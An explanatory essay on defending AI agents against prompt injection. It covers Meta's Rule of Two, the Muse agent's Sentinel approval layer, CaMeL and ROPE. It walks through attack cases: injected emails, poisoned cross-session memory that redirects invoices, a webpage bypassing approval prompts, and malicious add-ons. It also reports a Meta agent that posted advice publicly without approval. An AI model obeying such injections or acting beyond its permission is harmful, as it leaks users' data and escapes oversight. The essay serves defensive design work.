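Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. Muse reads web pages and email [A], has access to the accounts its user connects, such as a calendar or health app [B], and can send messages and make purchases [C]. Because it has all three properties, it needs supervision under Meta's rule. It also works in the background, the kind of use that Meta had said would be hard to fit within the rule.

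*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that the developers assumed the agent might be under attack and tried to limit the damage. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, divided into two security zones. The agent, its tools and the user's working files are in an isolated container called the "runtime cell" because Muse processes untrusted data there. A process with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. More sensitive data and the security services stay outside the cell. These services include classifiers that inspect the model's inputs and outputs for signs of injection.

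Muse uses substitute tokens and never sees the user's real credentials, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). For purchases, a Stripe payment service issues a single-use card number, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). A hijacked agent therefore has no password or reusable card number to leak. But it can still read and act through the connected accounts, so hiding the credentials narrows [B] without removing it.

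A separate system called Sentinel controls everything the agent sends out, and Sheasha writes that the agent can't override it. Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers the action and, if none does, requests the user's approval. It can also block the action. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can grant read and write access separately and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. The design resembles an idea in Meta's 2025 post. Tools would declare which of the three properties they have, and each call would succeed, fail or request approval according to the developer's policy.

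Sentinel meets the requirement for enforcement outside the agent, at least by design. It also addresses approval fatigue, which Meta's executives discussed with Axios. Muse asks the user to approve more sensitive actions and proceeds with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. Many of the sensitive requests, such as paying a restaurant deposit, are much easier for an ordinary user to judge than a shell command.

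Standing permissions bring back some of the risk because each one grants a capability, as an allowlist entry does. Suppose a user lets Muse email three builders about a renovation for a month, and one builder's message contains an injected instruction to forward the other two quotes. If the permission specifies only who may receive mail, it covers the forwarded message, so Sentinel does not request approval. A permission that also limited the contents could stop the leak, but the user would see more prompts.

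Meta also pays outsiders to find such failures. Its bug bounty offers up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. The rewards give researchers a reason to test the whole product and report what they find, but they don't show how secure Muse is.

In November 2026, the security firm NebuSec demonstrated in a laboratory that a malicious web page could expose a Muse user's private conversations without any approval prompt appearing. NebuSec says Muse's developers have fixed all the weaknesses it found, but Meta hasn't publicly confirmed this, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). Even a careful user can't refuse a request that never appears, so anyone testing an approval step has to check whether it can be bypassed as well as how people respond to it.

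## Whether two out of three is safe enough

Meta illustrated its rule with three overlapping circles, one for each property. It labelled the centre, where all three overlap, "danger" and the areas where only two overlap "safe". Willison liked the rule but soon objected to the "safe" label. He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state [AC] may do harm even without access to private systems or data. He also recognised that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

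Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, not just private ones. On this reading, an agent without [B] can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter". The agent might run in a tight sandbox, for example, or have no connection to production systems. Meta also changed the label for pairs of properties from "safe" to "lower risk". One of the post's authors explained that the rule is a minimum bar for preventing the worst results of prompt injection, not a sufficient level of security.

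### An agent with no secrets can still do damage

Suppose an agent with no access to private data reads industry news and posts summaries from a company's official social media account. An injection in a news article could make it announce a false product recall or send the company's followers a phishing link.

The rule prevents this only if the account counts as a sensitive system. The note on [B] in Meta's diagram lists private user data, company secrets, production settings, source code and "other sensitive data". A developer using that list could easily classify the agent as [AC] and let it run unsupervised. By Ayzenberg's definition, however, the account is sensitive because a false announcement would hurt the company, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

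Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule, but the developer still has to decide which systems count as sensitive, which is hard. It also means that if an agent can do serious damage by changing a system, that system is sensitive and the agent has both [B] and [C]. The developer must then give up either the untrusted text or the agent's power to act unsupervised. For harmful actions, this makes Meta's rule almost as strict as Chromium's.

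Ayzenberg's definition also covers only what matters to the agent's user. If the news agent posted from a new account with no followers and no company name, a bad post would do the company little harm, but an attacker could still use the account to send spam or abuse to strangers. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule doesn't address, so the developer of an [AC] agent has to consider separately who else its actions could hurt.

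### Private data that strangers wrote

In his notes on Meta's post, the security researcher Michael Bargury asks how a developer is supposed to tell spam, which is untrusted, from private email, which is sensitive. He calls this "the BIG problem". It also arises with other data. A customer database contains whatever people typed into the contact form. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an order history, which combines the user's own order numbers with product descriptions written by sellers.

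Meta's answer is to filter data by author. Bargury doubts this would work well for code, because programmers don't cryptographically sign most of their changes, so the recorded author is unproven. Even a proven author may not be someone the user wants the agent to obey. Ma and colleagues point out that an advertisement can carry a valid signature even though the user never asked for it.

Their own approach separates trusted from untrusted text within a record. It treats an order number generated by the shop's software as trusted, but not the product description beside it. If a file or web page has no verified author, all of it counts as untrusted, even if the user told the agent to read it. The approach works for databases with well-defined fields, but it can't separate the safe sentences of an email from the dangerous ones.

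A developer can mark one source as both [A] and [B], as with Email-Bot's inbox, so the overlap between them doesn't invalidate the rule. But the overlap leaves developers less choice than "choose two" suggests, because restricting [C] is often the only practical option.

### Memory that outlasts the session

Meta treats a fresh context window as a clean start, but many agents keep notes or files between sessions. Bargury asks whether changing state [C] includes changing the agent's own internal state. He guesses that Meta didn't mean to include it, but thinks it will be crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. Anthropic has also warned about poisoned memory.

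The following example shows how an attack could cross from one session to the next:

| Session | Properties | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | [AC] | The agent researches suppliers on the open web. An injected page makes it save a note that all invoices should also go to an outside address. |
| Tuesday | [BC] | The agent works only with the company's own records. It reads its note and sends the invoices to the attacker. |

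Each session appears to comply with the rule, but together they complete the attack. Counting memory as part of [C] wouldn't prevent this, because Monday's session already has [C]. If a session with [A] can write to the memory, the developer has to mark the memory as an untrustworthy input for every later session that reads it. Tuesday's session then has all three properties.

Memory can also carry secrets from one session to another. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that looks up one user's private budget and reveals it to a different user in a later session. They argue that labels on sensitive data must persist across sessions. Ma and colleagues similarly require that an agent write a value into a trusted record only if the platform generated the value or the value passed a check at least as strict as the one for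 any later use. A memory that stores the user's home airport could meet that standard, but free-form notes from web research could not.

This is a gap in the rule's wording, but a developer can close it by classifying memory like any other data source. The drawback is that an agent that saves notes from the web can't later use them while it has both [B] and [C], unless someone supervises it.

### Checks that follow the data

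Meta's properties apply to a whole session. Once Email-Bot has read a stranger's message, everything it does afterwards counts as suspect under the rule, including a reply that uses nothing from that message. Taint tracking is more selective because software labels each piece of data by its source and keeps that label with the data as it moves through the system, so a check can depend on where a particular value came from.

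Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) works this way. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. One model sees only the request and turns it into a short program, which a special interpreter then runs:

| Step | What the program does | What the interpreter does |
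|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the last email | Labels its contents as untrusted |
| 2 | Asks a second model, which has no tools, to find Bob's address in the email | Gives the address the same label, because it came from the email |
| 3 | Sends the reminder to that address | Allows this if the address is on a trusted list, and otherwise asks the user |

An injection in the email can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. The injection could still make the second model return the attacker's address, but the interpreter would find that the address isn't on the trusted list. The agent has all three of Meta's properties, yet it can write to known recipients without supervision.

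This flexibility requires more work, because someone has to write and maintain the policies and the user gets another approval request for every unknown recipient. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about such policies. CaMeL also has trouble with tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds. It completed none of the tasks when Ma and colleagues tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark that requires agents to change their plans as they work.

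Their own system, ROPE, lets the agent choose its steps as it works. Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and other trusted information and decides which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment. Whenever the agent tries to send data or change something, ordinary software checks that each sensitive value appears in an accepted source. If the user asks the agent to reply to Lily, for instance, the address may come from Lily's verified emails but not from a web page. Rewording an injection doesn't change the result of this check, because the software looks only at the value and its source.

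On AgentDyn, an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and the attack success rate fell to 0.3%. With DRIFT, the next best of the strong defences, it completed 18.3%. Against an automated attacker that adapted to each defence, ROPE's results barely changed, while the attack success rate against DRIFT rose from 7.1% to 28.5% with one of the models. ROPE was similarly secure with the other models tested, but all four models were well behind today's best, so the completion rates are weak evidence of how many tasks current agents would complete.

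ROPE's failures show the limits of tracking where data comes from. In one task, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, so the software couldn't distinguish the real number from one an attacker might have inserted, and it refused the payment. In another, the user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article. An injection in the article led the agent to send her a phishing link as well, and the software allowed the message because the user had chosen the recipient. Across all tests with fixed attacks, 21 of the 51 successful attacks put harmful content into a message to an approved destination.

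ROPE also depends on accurate records of who wrote what, a complete list of the values that could cause harm, and the quality of the model that sets the policy. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8. With Gemini 3 Flash instead, the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. They could bring it down to zero by preventing the model from loosening any default restriction, but with the cheaper models the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks.

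Meta's rule is cruder than CaMeL but can protect better against malicious tools. Qu and colleagues note that CaMeL's design assumes trustworthy tools, which is risky for agents with open collections of add-ons. Attackers planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons on ClawHub, which distributes add-ons for the agent OpenClaw. A malicious tool could secretly send out any data it receives, regardless of CaMeL's labels. If the developer removes [C] by blocking outgoing traffic in the operating system, the tool can't send that data out.

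### Grading actions and systems

Meta (2026) described a more detailed approach for its own infrastructure in June. Its guardrails depend on who is acting, what the action is, and which system or data it affects. Each agent has its own credentials, and its requests carry a signed token that identifies both the agent and the person it works for. Meta's classifiers rate the risk of each action and the importance of each asset, so deleting a table of employee records is high-risk, while deleting a table of made-up test data is not.

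Some actions are off limits to agents whatever the asset, such as creating new identities or raising their own privileges. Whether other actions are allowed depends on the asset. An agent may do anything to a temporary test database but can't modify a production database that contains security controls.

These grades help with the problem Ayzenberg's reply left open by giving a company a systematic way to decide which systems are sensitive. They also apply whether or not the agent has read untrusted text, so they can stop an agent's own mistakes as well as an attack. But they don't record where the agent's instructions came from, so a normally harmless action, such as sending a routine message, could pass even if an attacker had requested it.

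Most developers could not come close to doing this work. Meta has thousands of services and millions of data stores, which change constantly. It measures how often guardrails interrupt agents and replaces broad restrictions with narrower ones when the interruptions become too frequent. It plans to regularly test forbidden commands on non-production servers and to have an adversarial agent look for ways around the guardrails. Another system may act on an agent's behalf, which hides the agent's identity and bypasses any rule that depends on it. Meta expects some guardrails to fail and practises recovering data that agents could delete.

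For a small team, the Rule of Two is a better place to start than more precise controls, because it requires only a list of tools and data sources. More precise controls are worth the effort when the rule would block an important use.

### The agents people want

The rule may block many important uses. McKerchar writes that the agents companies already deploy often combine private data, untrusted content and external communication.

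ROPE tested a blanket restriction under which the software accepted only values from the user's own request. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed just 18.3% of tasks. When the software accepted any value the agent had found, the agent completed 35.0% of tasks, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded. Neither policy is Meta's rule, but the results suggest why people resist strict limits and why removing them is dangerous.

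Meta allows agents with all three properties under supervision, as with its own agent Muse, but people can tire of approval requests and stop checking them carefully. Meta also accepts "another reliable means of validation", and software that checks where values come from is a more promising candidate. It could let an agent read a stranger's email and book a meeting without asking anyone, as long as the sensitive values come from sources the user has chosen.

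In November 2025, Willison called the rule the best practical advice for building secure agents while there are no reliable defences against prompt injection. ROPE's results weaken that judgement for tasks with clearly identifiable values, such as payees and addresses. The judgement still holds for most other agents, because few platforms provide the records of authorship that ROPE needs. A combination of properties isn't safe just because it is popular, and a developer who can't properly supervise an agent that has it should still remove one of the properties.

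### Harm without an attacker

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs. The rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, and an incident at Meta in March 2026 shows how serious those can be.

A Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on a company forum. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to the engineer. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, quoting The Verge, reports that it instead posted the answer on the forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and this let engineers see sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to view. The exposure lasted almost two hours, according to Futurism, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Mann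 reported the incident in The Information (*Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*), and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had made no technical changes itself.

Nothing in these reports suggests a prompt injection. If the agent read only what colleagues had written, it had at most [B] and [C], and the rule would have allowed it to act unsupervised. An approval step enforced outside the model could have kept the answer off the forum, but the engineer might still have believed it and passed it on. Guardrails on agents wouldn't necessarily have stopped the harmful change, because a person made it.

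An attacker could exploit the same trust in an agent's answers. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives a paper a higher rating when its text describes it as the best work in its field. The text contains no instruction, and the agent makes no forbidden tool call. In ROPE's tests, 23 of the 51 successful attacks did harm only through the agent's reply, by getting the agent to recommend a particular hotel.

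Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious results of prompt injection. That is reasonable for a hotel recommendation, but the March incident shows that the harm can be serious. When people use an agent's advice to change access permissions or production systems, a wrong answer can do as much damage as a wrong action. Those changes need an independent check even if the agent can't make them itself.
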